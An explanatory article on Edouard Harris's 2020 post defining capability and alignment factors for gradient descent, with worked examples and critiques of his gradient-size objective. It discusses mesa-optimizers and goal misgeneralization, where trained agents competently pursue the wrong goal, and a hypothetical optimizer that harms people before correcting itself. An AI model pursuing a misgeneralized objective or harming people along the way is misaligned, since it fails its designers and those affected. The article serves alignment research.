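# Edouard Harris's definitions of capability and alignment in gradient descent

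## What problem was the post meant to solve?

*Defining capability and alignment in gradient descent* (2020) is a post by Edouard Harris on the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss how to make AI systems do what people want. Harris proposes formulas for how capable a training run is as an optimizer and how well it serves the objective its designers set. The post appeared in early November 2020, since Evan Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), dated 9 November, links to it. Harris announced it as the first of a series, and Hubinger, Rohin Shah, Jan Leike and Jeremie Harris reviewed early drafts. Edouard Harris later co-founded Gladstone AI, a company known for a report on how the US government should license advanced AI.

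Alignment researchers at the time were using "inner alignment" to mean two different problems. The more popular meaning relied on a distinction that still needed a precise definition, between what a system can do and what it is trying to do.

### Gradient descent and where it stops

A neural network turns inputs into outputs by way of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written θ. To train one, engineers choose a loss function L, which boils the network's errors on the training data down to a single number, and then look for parameters that make this number small. Gradient descent is the standard method. At each step the computer works out, for every parameter, the slope of the loss: how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew slightly. The list of all these slopes is the gradient, ∇L. Every parameter then moves a little way against its slope:

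θ(t+1) = θ(t) − ε∇L(θ(t))

Here t counts the steps, and ε, the learning rate, sets how far a given slope moves a parameter.

A single parameter is enough to see most of what can happen. Take the loss

L(θ) = 3θ⁴ − 4θ³ − 12θ² + 32

whose slope is 12θ(θ + 1)(θ − 2). Its graph has a shallow valley at θ = −1, where the loss is 27, a hilltop at θ = 0, where it is 32, and a deep valley at θ = 2, where it is 0. Suppose training starts at θ = 1. The loss there is 19 and the slope is −24, so with a learning rate of 0.01 the first step moves the parameter to 1.24 and the loss drops to about 13. Further steps bring the parameter ever closer to 2. Now suppose training starts at θ = −0.5 instead. The slope is +7.5, the parameter moves left, and the run ends in the shallow valley with a loss of 27. Nothing in the rule will ever move it out again.

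The learning rate can matter as much as the starting point. With ε = 0.05, a run that starts at θ = 1, on the slope of the deep valley, overshoots to 2.2, goes back to 1.36, then out to 2.59, and on the fourth step reaches −0.70, on the far side of the hill. It then settles in the shallow valley.

The slope is zero at −1, 0 and 2, so the rule subtracts nothing and the parameter stays where it is. Mathematicians call these values fixed points. The loss is lowest at 2, the global minimum. The fixed point at −1 is a local minimum, where the loss is lower than at nearby points only. The one at 0 is a maximum, and a run stays there only if it lands on it exactly, because the rule moves the parameter away from 0 on either side. Networks with more than one parameter also have saddle points, where the loss curves upward in one direction and downward in another, as x² − y² does at the origin. Every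 slope is zero there too, so gradient descent can stop at a saddle point even though the loss is lower nearby.

### Optimizers that produce optimizers

Harris borrowed his vocabulary from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues' *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented inside it. The definition depends on the system's internal structure. A bottle cap very reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did all the searching. They add that networks that classify images are generally not optimizers either.

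A trained network could, however, contain a search of its own, such as a planning procedure that predicts the results of different plans and picks the best. The training process, usually gradient descent, is then called the base optimizer, and the loss or reward it uses to select networks is the base objective. The network is called a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is the opposite of "meta", meaning below instead of above), and the standard its internal search uses to score plans is the mesa-objective. Programmers write down only the base objective. The mesa-objective is one that happened to give good results during training, and the two may disagree outside training.

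The authors illustrate this with a maze whose doors are all red throughout training. An agent that heads for doors and an agent that heads for red things earn the same reward there. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the second agent will navigate just as skilfully, but to a red object instead of a door.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced this kind of failure in a real trained system in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that it collects more reward, to train an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching a coin. The reward was correct from the start, but the coin always lay at the far right during training. When they moved the coin to random spots, the agent still got through the levels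 competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end. In another test they made the end wall passable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, which suggests that it had learned something like "move right". Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

### Two definitions of inner alignment

Hubinger and colleagues divided alignment into two problems. Outer alignment means closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers want, and inner alignment means closing the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective. This definition of inner alignment was the first of two that Harris found in use. It presupposes a mesa-optimizer, because a network that runs no search has no mesa-objective and so no gap to close.

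On the second definition, which Harris thought was more common, inner alignment fails "when your capabilities generalize but your objective does not". Generalizing here means carrying over from the training data to new situations. Harris credits Shah with the intuition behind this definition, which is that a system that is both outer-aligned and inner-aligned should be trying to do what people want. If outer alignment guarantees only that the base objective is good, then inner alignment must cover everything else needed to get the system to pursue that objective, whether or not the system contains a search. The 2019 paper uses almost the same phrase, but to describe what a misaligned mesa-optimizer might do. The later definition is wider because it doesn't require a mesa-optimizer.

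A hypothetical spacecraft shows how the two definitions of inner alignment differ. In *Malign generalization without internal search*, Matthew Barnett imagines training an agent to land on the moon in a simulator where the landing pad is always red. The pair of flags around a patch of ground is what makes it a landing pad, but the agent learns to go by the color. Its whole program is a short list of rules. If red ground lies to the left, it runs the left thruster at 45% and the right at 50%; if red ground lies to the right, it does the reverse; if red ground lies directly below, it runs both at 35%. In a place with a blue landing pad and a red crater, the agent will steer competently into the crater. This is an inner alignment failure on the broader definition, but it cannot be one on the 2019 definition, because the program doesn't compare plans or contain an objective.

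Barnett had made a similar point in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* with a small network that has to collect keys to open chests and does well in training just by heading for the nearest key. Langosco and colleagues later built a game of this sort. Their agent earned reward only for opening chests, and it trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. When given twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys, even though half were useless. It is unknown whether that agent, or the one in CoinRun, ran any internal search, and the researchers say explicitly that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. Both results count as failures on the broader definition, but telling whether they count on the narrower one would require looking inside the networks.

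Hubinger was not persuaded by the lander example. In the comments under Barnett's post, he argued that an agent which switches between complex routines is still optimizing, only with an objective that comes in pieces. He also argued that a system probably needs real search before its capabilities become robust enough to be dangerous. Barnett replied that one can invent an objective for anything, even a calculator, and that doing so doesn't explain how it works. Hubinger's second point is stronger, but it concerns how much the search-free cases matter in practice and doesn't resolve the difference between the two definitions.

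The choice of definition also affects what researchers try. Shah, commenting on Barnett's earlier post, observed that someone who holds the narrow definition may look for the mesa-objective in a network's weights and check it, a plan he did not expect to work for risky systems that fall outside the definition. Hubinger explained why he accepts the restriction in an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. He argued that two networks can behave identically throughout training and differently afterwards, so their behavior in training cannot show which kind of network one has. To estimate which kind gradient descent is more likely to produce, researchers have to know what each looks like inside, and only a definition based on internal structure provides that knowledge. In his post of 9 November, Hubinger kept "inner alignment" for the narrow meaning.

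### Why capability needed a definition, and why gradient descent

The narrow definition compares two objectives without mentioning capability. Applying the broader one requires considering capability, because a system that does badly in a new situation may still have its skills but be pursuing the wrong goal, or may just have stopped working. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), published two years after Harris's post, illustrates the difference with an agent that must visit colored spheres in a particular order. In training, the agent learned to follow an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skillfully avoided obstacles as it followed the bot and kept losing points, even though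 it could observe its losses. Only this second failure fits the broader definition. It was also the worse failure, because the agent scored well below zero, while an agent that stands still or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1.

Failures of capability and failures of alignment are easy to tell apart by eye, but the difference is hard to define. Shah and colleagues, whose account does not require a network to perform any internal search, call it "quite challenging" to define a capability in a neural network. They settle for a provisional test, on which a model is capable of a task if it needs only a little tuning to do the task well, compared with learning it from scratch. Langosco and colleagues used statistics to test whether an agent's path is more probable if it is pursuing some reward or if it is following a fixed routine with no goal. The method worked in a small grid world, where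 it put the probability of a goal at over 99.9% for an agent that reliably went to the wrong square and at about 7% for one that broke down. They concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments. They also find the distinction difficult to draw at all in supervised learning, where a network learns to match given answers instead of collecting reward.

Harris asked about the training process instead of the trained network. Nobody can read a network's goals, if it has any, from its parameters, but the rule for gradient descent can be written in one line. Harris chose it because it is well defined, complex enough to be interesting, and simple enough for exact mathematical statements. The network in the example is the output of this process and need not be an optimizer.

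That network is a small language model, which takes in text and gives a probability for every word that might come next. Its loss is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that actually followed, averaged over all N training examples. The loss on an example is 0.69 if the model gave the right word a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it a probability of one in a hundred. Harris also uses the entire training set at every step, which nobody would do with a real system. This makes the loss depend only on the parameters, so the starting point and the learning rates determine the whole run, as in the one-parameter example.

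Harris then supposes that outer alignment is solved and that this loss is the only thing anyone cares about. On the broader definition, the remaining problem is to get gradient descent to optimize for it. In the 2019 vocabulary of Hubinger and colleagues, gradient descent is the base optimizer and the network may be a mesa-optimizer. Harris instead applies these terms one level up, so that the base optimizer is the person who designs the network and starts the training, and gradient descent is the mesa-optimizer to which that person delegates the work.

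A delegate of this kind can follow its rule exactly and still leave the designer with a poor result. In the one-parameter example, with a learning rate of 0.01, two runs follow the same rule and both reach a fixed point, but the run from θ = 1 ends with a loss of 0 and the run from θ = −0.5 ends with a loss of 27. Harris wanted definitions that would determine whether the second run is less capable or less well aligned than the first.

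## How does the post define capability and alignment?

Harris argues that the run stuck in the shallow valley is less well aligned than the other. He starts from gradient descent and the quantity that its update rule brings to zero.

### From the loss to the gradient size

The loss of the small language model is

L(t) = −(1/N) Σᵢ yᵢ · log softmax(f(xᵢ, θ(t)))

Here xᵢ is the text in the i-th training example, f is the network, and θ(t) is its parameters after t steps. The network produces a raw score for every word in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The list yᵢ has a 1 for the word that came next and a 0 everywhere else, so multiplying it by the logarithms of the probabilities leaves only the logarithm for that word.

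Harris wants a single number that is zero only at a fixed point, so he adds up the sizes of the slopes:

G(t) = Σⱼ |∂L/∂θⱼ|

Here ∂L/∂θⱼ is the slope of the loss with respect to parameter j. Without the absolute values, slopes of +3 and −3 would cancel out.

Training therefore stops only where G = 0. Harris adds that whenever G is above zero, gradient descent pushes it back toward zero with a force proportional to G. He concludes that G, not L, is the "true objective" of gradient descent, a step he soon conceded was wrong. In the one-parameter example, G is zero at −1, 0 and 2, where the loss is 27, 32 and 0. If G is the objective, all three points are equally good places to stop, but only the last has the low loss the designer wants. Harris considers this mismatch the core of the inner alignment problem for gradient descent.

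### Optimizers A, B and C

Harris then compares two optimizers, A and B, that have the same network, data and learning rates but start from different parameters. A starts in the basin of attraction of the global minimum, the region from which gradient descent reaches that minimum, while B starts in the basin of a local minimum. The runs from θ = 1 and θ = −0.5 are such a pair. Both optimizers bring G to zero, so Harris calls them equally capable with respect to their true objective. He calls A better aligned because it ends with the lower loss, though on this account that low loss is a side effect of bringing G to zero.

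Optimizer C starts at the same point as A, but its learning rate stays constant while A's shrinks toward zero during training. Harris supposes that C heads for the same global minimum but keeps overshooting it and circles it chaotically forever. Its gradient size then never settles to a single value, so he uses the long-run average, which stays above zero. C also has a worse loss than A because it never gets G down. Harris calls C less capable than A and describes its performance on the loss as "capability-limited".

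A constant learning rate is not enough to cause this when every step uses the whole training set. Close to a minimum where the loss has curvature a (the rate at which its slope changes), each step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − εa. The run settles if εa is below 2 and overshoots further each time if it is above 2. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) explain this for exactly quadratic losses in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*. The example loss has curvature 72 at θ = 2, so the threshold is a learning rate of about 0.028. Starting from θ = 1, the run reaches the bottom of the deep valley with a constant rate of 0.01 but never does with 0.03. At 0.03, the overshooting stops growing because the valley is not exactly quadratic, and the run ends up alternating permanently between 1.70 and 2.20.

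That motion is regular, and chaos requires larger steps. In *Stochasticity of Deterministic Gradient Descent* (2020), Kong and Tao describe how gradient descent within a single valley goes from a cycle of two points to longer and longer cycles, and then to chaos, as the learning rate grows.

Optimizer A's learning rate must decay slowly enough for the optimizer to reach a minimum. If the rate starts at 0.01 and halves at every step, the run from θ = 1 stalls near θ = 1.49, where the slope is still about −23.

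Harris's Optimizer C is nevertheless close to what happens in practice. When Cohen, Kaur and colleagues trained image classifiers on full batches at constant learning rates, the curvature in the steepest direction usually rose until it reached 2/ε and then hovered there. The loss went up and down from step to step but fell over longer stretches. For standard networks on a standard set of images, learning rates small enough to avoid this were too small to be useful. The researchers also found that the curvature typically drops late in training with cross-entropy, which is the loss in Harris's example, so it is less clear that such a run would circle forever.

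The contrast between A and C also holds for RMSProp, a widely used variant of gradient descent that divides each slope by a running average of its recent size. *The Dynamics of RMSProp Beyond the Stability Threshold* (Loh, Mireles-James and colleagues, 2026) proves for quadratic losses that above a critical learning rate RMSProp may not converge, but always ends up within a distance of the minimum proportional to the learning rate. Lowering the rate late in training should therefore bring it closer to the minimum.

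### Definition 1: capability

Harris turns these comparisons into two formulas. The first gives the capability of an optimizer with respect to an objective L:

C = lim(T→∞) (1/T) Σ(t=1 to T) [L(t) − L(0)]

Harris describes capability as the amount by which an optimizer improves its objective. He measures it as C, the current loss minus the starting loss, averaged over every step of an infinitely long run. Because a loss improves by falling, C is negative, and the more capable of two optimizers has the lower C.

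If the loss settles at a final value, the average settles at the total change, because the early steps count for less as the run gets longer. The run from θ = 1 with a learning rate of 0.01 starts at a loss of 19 and approaches 0. Its average change is −16.7 after 10 steps, −18.8 after 100 and −18.98 after 1,000, approaching the C value of −19.

Adam Shimi, commenting on the post, first wondered why Harris summed over all the steps instead of dividing the final change, L(T) − L(0), by T. He then realized that his formula would almost always end up at zero, and Harris agreed. The total change stops growing once the loss settles, while T keeps increasing. In the same run, Shimi's formula gives −1.9 after 10 steps, −0.19 after 100 and −0.019 after 1,000.

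For runs that settle, using the final change without the division gives the same result as Definition 1. The averaging is needed for runs like Optimizer C's, whose loss has no final value. In the run that alternates between 1.70 and 2.20, the loss alternates between about 2.69 and 1.53, so the average is 2.11 and C is −16.9.

Later work on real networks also uses averages, but of the parameters rather than the losses. In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) argue that the exact path of an oscillating run is hard to analyze, while the smoothed path of its parameters is often manageable. In the example, the parameter averages 1.95, where the loss is only 0.09. Harris averages the losses themselves and gets 2.11, so his measure includes the loss that the oscillation adds.

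Capability, C, does not depend on how fast gradient descent converges. With a learning rate of 0.0001, the run from θ = 1 takes roughly a hundred times as many steps to get equally close to the minimum, but its capability is still −19.

### Definition 2: alignment

The second formula compares the progress of two optimizers. The base optimizer has the objective L, and the mesa-optimizer has the objective G. The alignment factor is

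α = lim(T→∞) Σ[L(t) − L(0)] / Σ[G(t) − G(0)]

with both sums running from t = 1 to T. If both capabilities are finite, and the one in the denominator is not zero, this is the same as

α = C(base) / C(mesa)

When L and G both fall, both capabilities are negative and α is positive. In that case, α is the number of units the loss falls for each unit the gradient size falls. Harris writes that α measures how far progress on the mesa-objective will "drag along" the base objective.

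Harris gave no numerical example, but α can be calculated for a loss function with one parameter. The run from θ = 1 starts with a loss of 19 and a gradient size of 24 and ends with both at zero, so the changes are −19 and −24, and α = 19/24, or 0.79. The run from θ = −0.5 starts with a loss of 29.69 and a gradient size of 7.5 and ends with a loss of 27 and a gradient size of zero, so the changes are −2.69 and −7.5, and α = 0.36. Dividing the loss function by three would divide all of these changes by three and leave both values of α the same.

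| Run | Start | Learning rate | C(base) | C(mesa) | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like Optimizer A | 1 | 0.01 | −19 | −24 | 0.79 |
| Like Optimizer B | −0.5 | 0.01 | −2.69 | −7.5 | 0.36 |
| Like Optimizer C | 1 | 0.03 | −16.9 | −7.6 | 2.24 |

The formula matches Harris's intuition that A is more aligned than B, but not his intuition that they are equally capable. He called them equally capable because both end with a gradient size of zero, but Definition 1 measures the change from the start, and A's starting gradient size is more than three times B's. For any run that reaches a fixed point, C(mesa) is minus the starting gradient size.

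The third run is less capable than the first on both objectives, as Harris said of Optimizer C, and lowering its learning rate would improve both. But its alignment factor doesn't fit, because at 2.24 it is nearly three times that of the run that reaches the global minimum. The factor is high because the oscillation keeps the gradient size at about 16.4, which removes most of the progress on G, while the average loss stays low. A higher α therefore doesn't always mean a better result for the designer.

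### Delegating to gradient descent

Rearranging the ratio gives

C(base) = α · C(mesa)

which Harris reads as a statement about delegation. A person who hands a goal over to a subordinate achieves as much as the subordinate's skill at their own goals, multiplied by how well those goals serve the one handed over. In training, the subordinate is gradient descent. Harris also argued for treating the designer as the base optimizer in a comment on *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, though Hubinger replied that he did not find this way of looking at it helpful.

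The equation C(base) = α × C(mesa) is true by definition, because Harris defines α as C(base) divided by C(mesa), so no experiment could disprove it. It also doesn't imply that capability and alignment can be adjusted separately. Changing only the learning rate between the first and third runs in the table changes both α and C(mesa).

Harris concludes from the equation that adding neurons to a network can improve alignment without systematically increasing the capability of gradient descent. He calls this unintuitive, as people tend to say that the extra neurons make gradient descent more capable. He reasons that gradient descent may bring G to zero just as well on a small network as on a large one, but the large one reaches a lower loss. This again judges capability by where G ends up. Definition 1 also depends on where G starts, and a larger network has more slopes to add up, so C(mesa)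 may differ between the two.

### Robustness, generalization and inner alignment

The definitions so far describe one run with one dataset and one starting point, and a small change to either can change the result a lot. With a learning rate of 0.01, a start at θ = 0.05 leads into the deep valley and gives a C(base) of about −32. A start at −0.05, just across the hilltop, gives about −5. Since real systems are regularly given data that differ from their training data, Harris wanted to know which properties hold despite such changes.

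Definition 3 concerns robustness. Let δ be some finite change to an optimizer, for example to its data or its starting parameters. The capability of the optimizer is robust to that change if

C(optimizer) ≈ C(optimizer + δ)

and the alignment between two optimizers is robust if α stays about the same when either or both of them change. The post does not say how close the values have to be. In the example, moving the start from 1 to 1.1 leads to the same minimum, yet α falls from 0.79 to 0.66.

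Definition 4 treats generalization as a special case of robustness in which only the objective changes, from L to another objective L′. Capability generalizes to L′ if C stays about the same under the new objective. For alignment, only the base optimizer's objective changes, and the mesa-optimizer stays the same. In training, this means asking how well the same run of gradient descent would have served a designer who wanted something slightly different.

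Harris defines a mesa-optimizer as inner-aligned with its base optimizer if α, the alignment factor, "remains robustly high" under the variations in data that either of them is likely to encounter. The factor must be high as well as robust, because one that stayed low on every dataset would also be robust. Harris hoped to measure this in real systems, and he wondered whether alignment would improve as networks got larger or fall off sharply beyond some size.

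### Weak and strong alignment

Because C and α are limits, nothing that happens during a finite part of the run affects them. If the loss shot up to a million for the first thousand steps and then followed its usual course down to zero, the average would still converge to the same value. Harris saw that this could matter a great deal for a system that acts in the world. He imagines one that eventually optimizes perfectly for human happiness, but removes people's brains before it learns that they don't want this. It then corrects the error and grows everyone a new body, so the definitions would count it as aligned.

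In his milder example, the optimizer is allowed to break a vase as long as it will put the vase back together in the long run. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had already used a vase to illustrate a different problem. In that example, a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room is likely to knock over a vase in its path, because the reward leaves the vase out. The objective in Harris's example may cover the vase, but the problem remains because his definition depends only on how things end.

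Harris therefore suggests two kinds of alignment. Weak alignment, which the formulas express, concerns the limit of endless training. Strong alignment would also cover the training before that limit, with guarantees such as performance no worse than x over the next N steps. Harris leaves its rigorous definition for later. Such a guarantee would have to allow for temporary rises in loss, since the loss in experiments by Cohen, Kaur and colleagues sometimes spiked during ordinary training before it continued to fall. Harris also accepts that some good outcomes might be reachable only through bad ones, though he doubts it. He takes the success of large networks as one sign that gradual improvement is often possible.

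Charlie Steiner commented that weak alignment may be easy to get. Annealing makes random jumps that are larger on average where the loss is high, and gradually reduces them. Given enough time, it should work for practically any loss. In the one-parameter example, the jumps would eventually carry the run that starts at θ = −0.5 over the hill. Steiner thinks people don't add such jumps to gradient descent because they expect worse results in the short term, which is a matter of strong alignment. Harris replied that annealing would also change the mesa-objective, so its effect on alignment would depend on how well the optimizer did on the new objective and how much that improved the loss.

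## Is gradient descent really trying to shrink its gradients?

In a comment on the post, Charlie Steiner doubted that G was the real objective and suggested "looking for stable equilibria and just calling them as such". An equilibrium is a fixed point, and it is stable if the update rule brings the parameters back after a small push. In the one-parameter example, the valleys at −1 and 2 are stable and the hilltop at 0 is not. But G is zero at all three, so it doesn't distinguish the valleys, where runs end up, from the hilltop, which runs leave.

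Harris called the objection reasonable, but his first reply concerned a different weakness. He wrote that G is unique only up to multiplication by a positive number and addition of a constant, so the alignment factor isn't unique either. He planned experiments on a couple of real systems to see how much this mattered. He conceded more in his answer to Rohin Shah, who had posted a draft summary of the post for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of alignment research. Harris told Shah that his formula for the mesa-objective was wrong, that Steiner had correctly alluded to the problem, and that he was working on a correction. No correction seems to have followed, and *Defining capability and alignment in gradient descent* still had the original formula in July 2026.

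Harris did not explain in that comment what was wrong with G, but a run that starts near the hilltop shows it.

### Runs that increase G

Suppose training starts at θ = 0.01, just to the right of the hilltop, with a learning rate of 0.01. G is 0.24 there. It rises at each of the next 21 steps, to about 25, while the loss falls from 32 to 16. G then drops to zero as θ settles at 2. An optimizer that minimized G would have stayed near the hilltop, where G was already close to zero.

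Curvature explains the rise. With one parameter, a small step multiplies the slope by roughly 1 − εa, where a is the curvature. In a valley the curvature is positive and the slope shrinks. At the hilltop the curvature is −24, so with ε = 0.01 the slope grows by about 24% per step. The example loss has negative curvature everywhere between θ = −0.55 and θ = 1.22, so moving downhill on L within that range increases G.

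The runs from θ = 1 and θ = −0.5, which stood in for Harris's Optimizers A and B, both start inside this stretch. Gradient descent moves right from θ = 1 and left from θ = −0.5. A program that minimized G by following its slope downward in small steps would move in the opposite direction each time, climb to the hilltop, and stop there with a loss of 32, the worst result available to it.

Harris was right that training stops only where G is zero and that the push on the parameters is proportional to G. The distances the parameters move in a step add up to exactly ε times G. But this means G measures the run's speed and doesn't measure its direction. A hiker who walks downhill, faster on steeper ground, will stop where the ground is flat without having looked for flat ground.

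The loss does fall at each step, provided the steps are small enough. If K is the largest curvature along the way, in absolute value, and ε is below 2/K, each step lowers L by at least

ε(1 − εK/2) × (the sum of the squared slopes)

The example has K = 72 between −1 and 2, so with ε = 0.01 the guaranteed drop is 0.0064 times the squared slope. At θ = 1 the guaranteed drop is 3.7, and the actual drop is 6.0. The minima of L are also exactly the two stable equilibria that Steiner's suggestion identifies.

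### Why runs rarely end at a saddle point

A single hilltop in one dimension might be a special case. Large networks have far more saddle points than this example, and Harris's argument depends on treating them as acceptable endpoints for gradient descent. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) proved in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* that, under fairly mild conditions, gradient descent almost never ends at a saddle point.

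They prove that gradient descent from a random start has zero probability of converging to any given strict saddle, which they define as a fixed point where the loss curves downward in at least one direction. Strict saddles include hilltops like the one at 0. They assume that the loss has continuous second derivatives, that some constant K limits how fast the gradient can change anywhere, and that the learning rate is constant and below 1/K. The starting point must be drawn from a distribution with a density, so that no single point or thin surface has a positive probability.

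The proof begins close to the saddle, where the loss is nearly quadratic. Each step multiplies the displacement along a direction of curvature λ by 1 − ελ. This factor is below 1 where the loss curves upward, so the displacement shrinks, and above 1 where the loss curves downward, so the displacement grows. A run can therefore reach the saddle only if it has no displacement in the downward directions, which confines it to a surface of zero volume. To find all the starting points that lead to this surface, Lee and colleagues run gradient descent backward. With a learning rate below 1/K, each step has a unique and smooth inverse, which cannot give a set of zero volume a positive volume.

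Lee and colleagues illustrate this with the loss ½x² + ¼y⁴ − ½y², which has a saddle point at the origin and minima at y = 1 and y = −1, both with x = 0. A run that starts exactly on the x-axis goes to the saddle and stays there. Suppose instead that the run starts slightly off the axis, at x = 1 and y = 0.0001, with a learning rate of 0.1. G begins at about 1 and falls to 0.016 after about 46 steps, as the run nears the saddle. Up to this point, the run looks just like successful minimization of G. But y has been growing by about 10% per step, and this growth now moves the run away from the saddle. G rises back to 0.38 before falling to zero at the minimum.

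The theorem assumes a global limit on curvature, which the one-parameter example breaks because the curvature of a fourth-degree polynomial grows without limit. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) gives a case without a global limit in which the conclusion still holds. For this example, the interval from −1 to 2 is enough. Runs that start there with ε = 0.01 never leave it, the curvature inside is at most 72 in absolute value, and 0.01 is less than 1/72. The only starting point in the interval that leads to the hilltop is the hilltop itself.

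Harris gave Optimizer A a shrinking learning rate, which the theorem of Lee and colleagues does not cover. *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) extends the theorem to learning rates that change from step to step and applies it to networks that only multiply their input by a series of matrices. For these networks, every fixed point is either a strict saddle or a global minimum among matrices of the same rank. Gradient descent therefore avoids nearly all the bad endpoints that Harris worried about.

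Even when gradient descent eventually avoids a saddle, it can spend a long time near it. *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2018) cautions that convergence with probability one need not be fast. In the example, the delay is modest. A run that starts 10⁻¹⁶ from the hilltop takes about 150 steps to get 0.01 away. Other losses can delay a run for much longer, and someone who watched only that part of training might well conclude that it was converging. This doesn't help Harris's definitions, though, because they concern the limit of endless training.

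Perfectly flat points, where the slope and curvature are both zero, are an exception. One example is θ = 0 for the loss θ³. If gradient descent starts at a small positive θ, it slowly approaches 0 but never passes it, even though the loss is lower at negative θ. Lee and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption, and they note that for some losses, even testing whether a flat point is a minimum is hard.

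The theorem also requires a smaller learning rate than is typical in practice. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that the curvature of real networks tends to rise to about 2/ε, which makes the learning rate roughly twice what the theorem allows. The local part of the argument still holds, because 1 − ελ is above 1 for any learning rate when λ is negative, but the backward part depends on small steps. So the theorem doesn't strictly cover ordinary training, but larger steps are no reason to expect strict saddles to attract runs.

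### What the mistake does to the alignment factor

C(mesa) depends on the starting value of G, so starting in a flat region of the loss makes C(mesa) tiny. This makes α huge, because C(mesa) is its denominator.

| Start | Final loss | C(base) | C(mesa) | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | −32.0 | −0.24 | 133 |
| −0.01 | 27 | −5.0 | −0.24 | 21 |
| 1 | 0 | −19.0 | −24.0 | 0.79 |
| −0.5 | 27 | −2.7 | −7.5 | 0.36 |
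| 2.1 | 0 | −0.38 | −7.8 | 0.05 |

All five runs use a learning rate of 0.01. The run from −0.01 ends in the shallow valley, yet its α is more than 25 times that of the run from θ = 1, which reaches the lowest possible loss. The run from 2.1 starts almost at the global minimum and goes straight there, and it has the lowest α. Within the basin of the deep valley, α can take any positive value. It grows without limit as the starting point approaches the hilltop and shrinks toward zero as the starting point approaches the minimum. Here α mostly reflects how steep the loss is at the starting point, although Harris wanted it to express how well gradient descent serves the designer.

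Optimizer C, which never settles, does even worse. It starts at 0.01 again, but with the learning rate raised to 0.03, and within ten steps it falls into the same oscillation as the earlier run from θ = 1. On average, the loss falls by about 30 while G rises by about 16, so C(mesa) is positive and α is −1.8. Under Harris's definitions, this optimizer is bad at its own objective and misaligned with the designer's, even though it has removed over 90% of the loss.

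The lack of uniqueness that Harris admitted in his first reply is a smaller problem. Adding a constant to G changes nothing, because the definitions use only differences from the starting value. Doubling G halves every α, so a single α means little by itself, but the order of the runs stays the same. Comparisons become unreliable when the parameters have different units. Suppose an engineer stores 2θ instead of θ and multiplies the learning rate by four. The run passes through exactly the same losses, but every slope is half as large, so α doubles.

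One repair is to replace G with L. The two objectives are then identical, so α equals 1 for every run whose loss changes on average. The run that gets stuck in the shallow valley is now as aligned as the run that reaches the deep one, but it is less capable, with a C of −2.7 against −19, because it searches only its immediate surroundings and misses the better valley. This reverses Harris's initial verdict, and α no longer distinguishes between the runs in his own example.

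### Do extra neurons improve alignment?

Harris's claim that extra neurons improve alignment but not capability overlooks the starting value of G, which can be larger in a larger network.

Imagine a network that has to learn the right answer to two questions, and suppose that the right answer is 1 both times. It has one neuron for each question, with weights w₁ and w₂ that serve directly as its answers. The loss is

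L = ½(w₁ − 1)² + ½(w₂ − 1)²

and both weights start at zero. A smaller network lacks the second neuron, so its answer to the second question is always 0.

In the small network, training lowers the loss from 1 to ½ and G from 1 to 0, so C(base) is −½, C(mesa) is −1, and α is ½. In the large network, the loss goes from 1 to 0 and G from 2 to 0, so C(base) is −1, C(mesa) is −2, and α is again ½. The extra neuron doubles the capability of gradient descent and leaves its alignment unchanged, which is the opposite of what Harris concluded.

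Spare neurons can even lower α. Suppose a network answers a single question with the sum of n weights, which all start at zero, and the right answer is again 1. Given a small enough learning rate, the loss falls from ½ to 0 for any n. Every weight has a starting slope of −1, so G starts at n, and α is 1/(2n). By these definitions, a network with a hundred weights is a hundred times more capable and a hundred times less aligned than a network with one, although both end up giving the same answer. If the network averages its weights instead of adding them, each slope has size 1/n, G starts at 1, and the effect disappears.

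These networks show that Harris's conclusion does not follow from his definitions, and that the result can depend on a scaling convention that does not affect what the network learns. They are much too simple to show how α would behave in a language model.

### What gradient descent does follow

With extremely small steps, gradient descent traces the path of steepest descent on L. Larger steps make it depart from that path a little, because each step uses the slope at its starting point and ignores how the slope changes on the way. David Barrett and Benoit Dherin showed in *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020) that one can account for most of this departure by changing the loss. To a good approximation, gradient descent follows the path of steepest descent on

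L + (ε/4) × (the sum of the squared slopes)

The extra term resembles Harris's G, but with squares in place of absolute values. Gradient descent therefore does have a slight bias toward small gradients, through a correction to the loss that vanishes as the learning rate goes to zero. At θ = 1 in the example, with ε = 0.01, the loss is 19 and the extra term is 1.4. The correction flattens the hilltop slightly, changing its curvature from −24 to about −21, but it remains a hilltop and runs still leave it. Optimizer A's learning rate shrinks toward zero, so for it this bias fades during training.

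The approximation holds only for small steps, and it breaks down once the parameters begin to bounce from one side of a valley to the other. In their work on central flows, Cohen, Damian and colleagues find that the parameters' average position then still moves downhill on the loss, but is also pushed toward regions of lower curvature.

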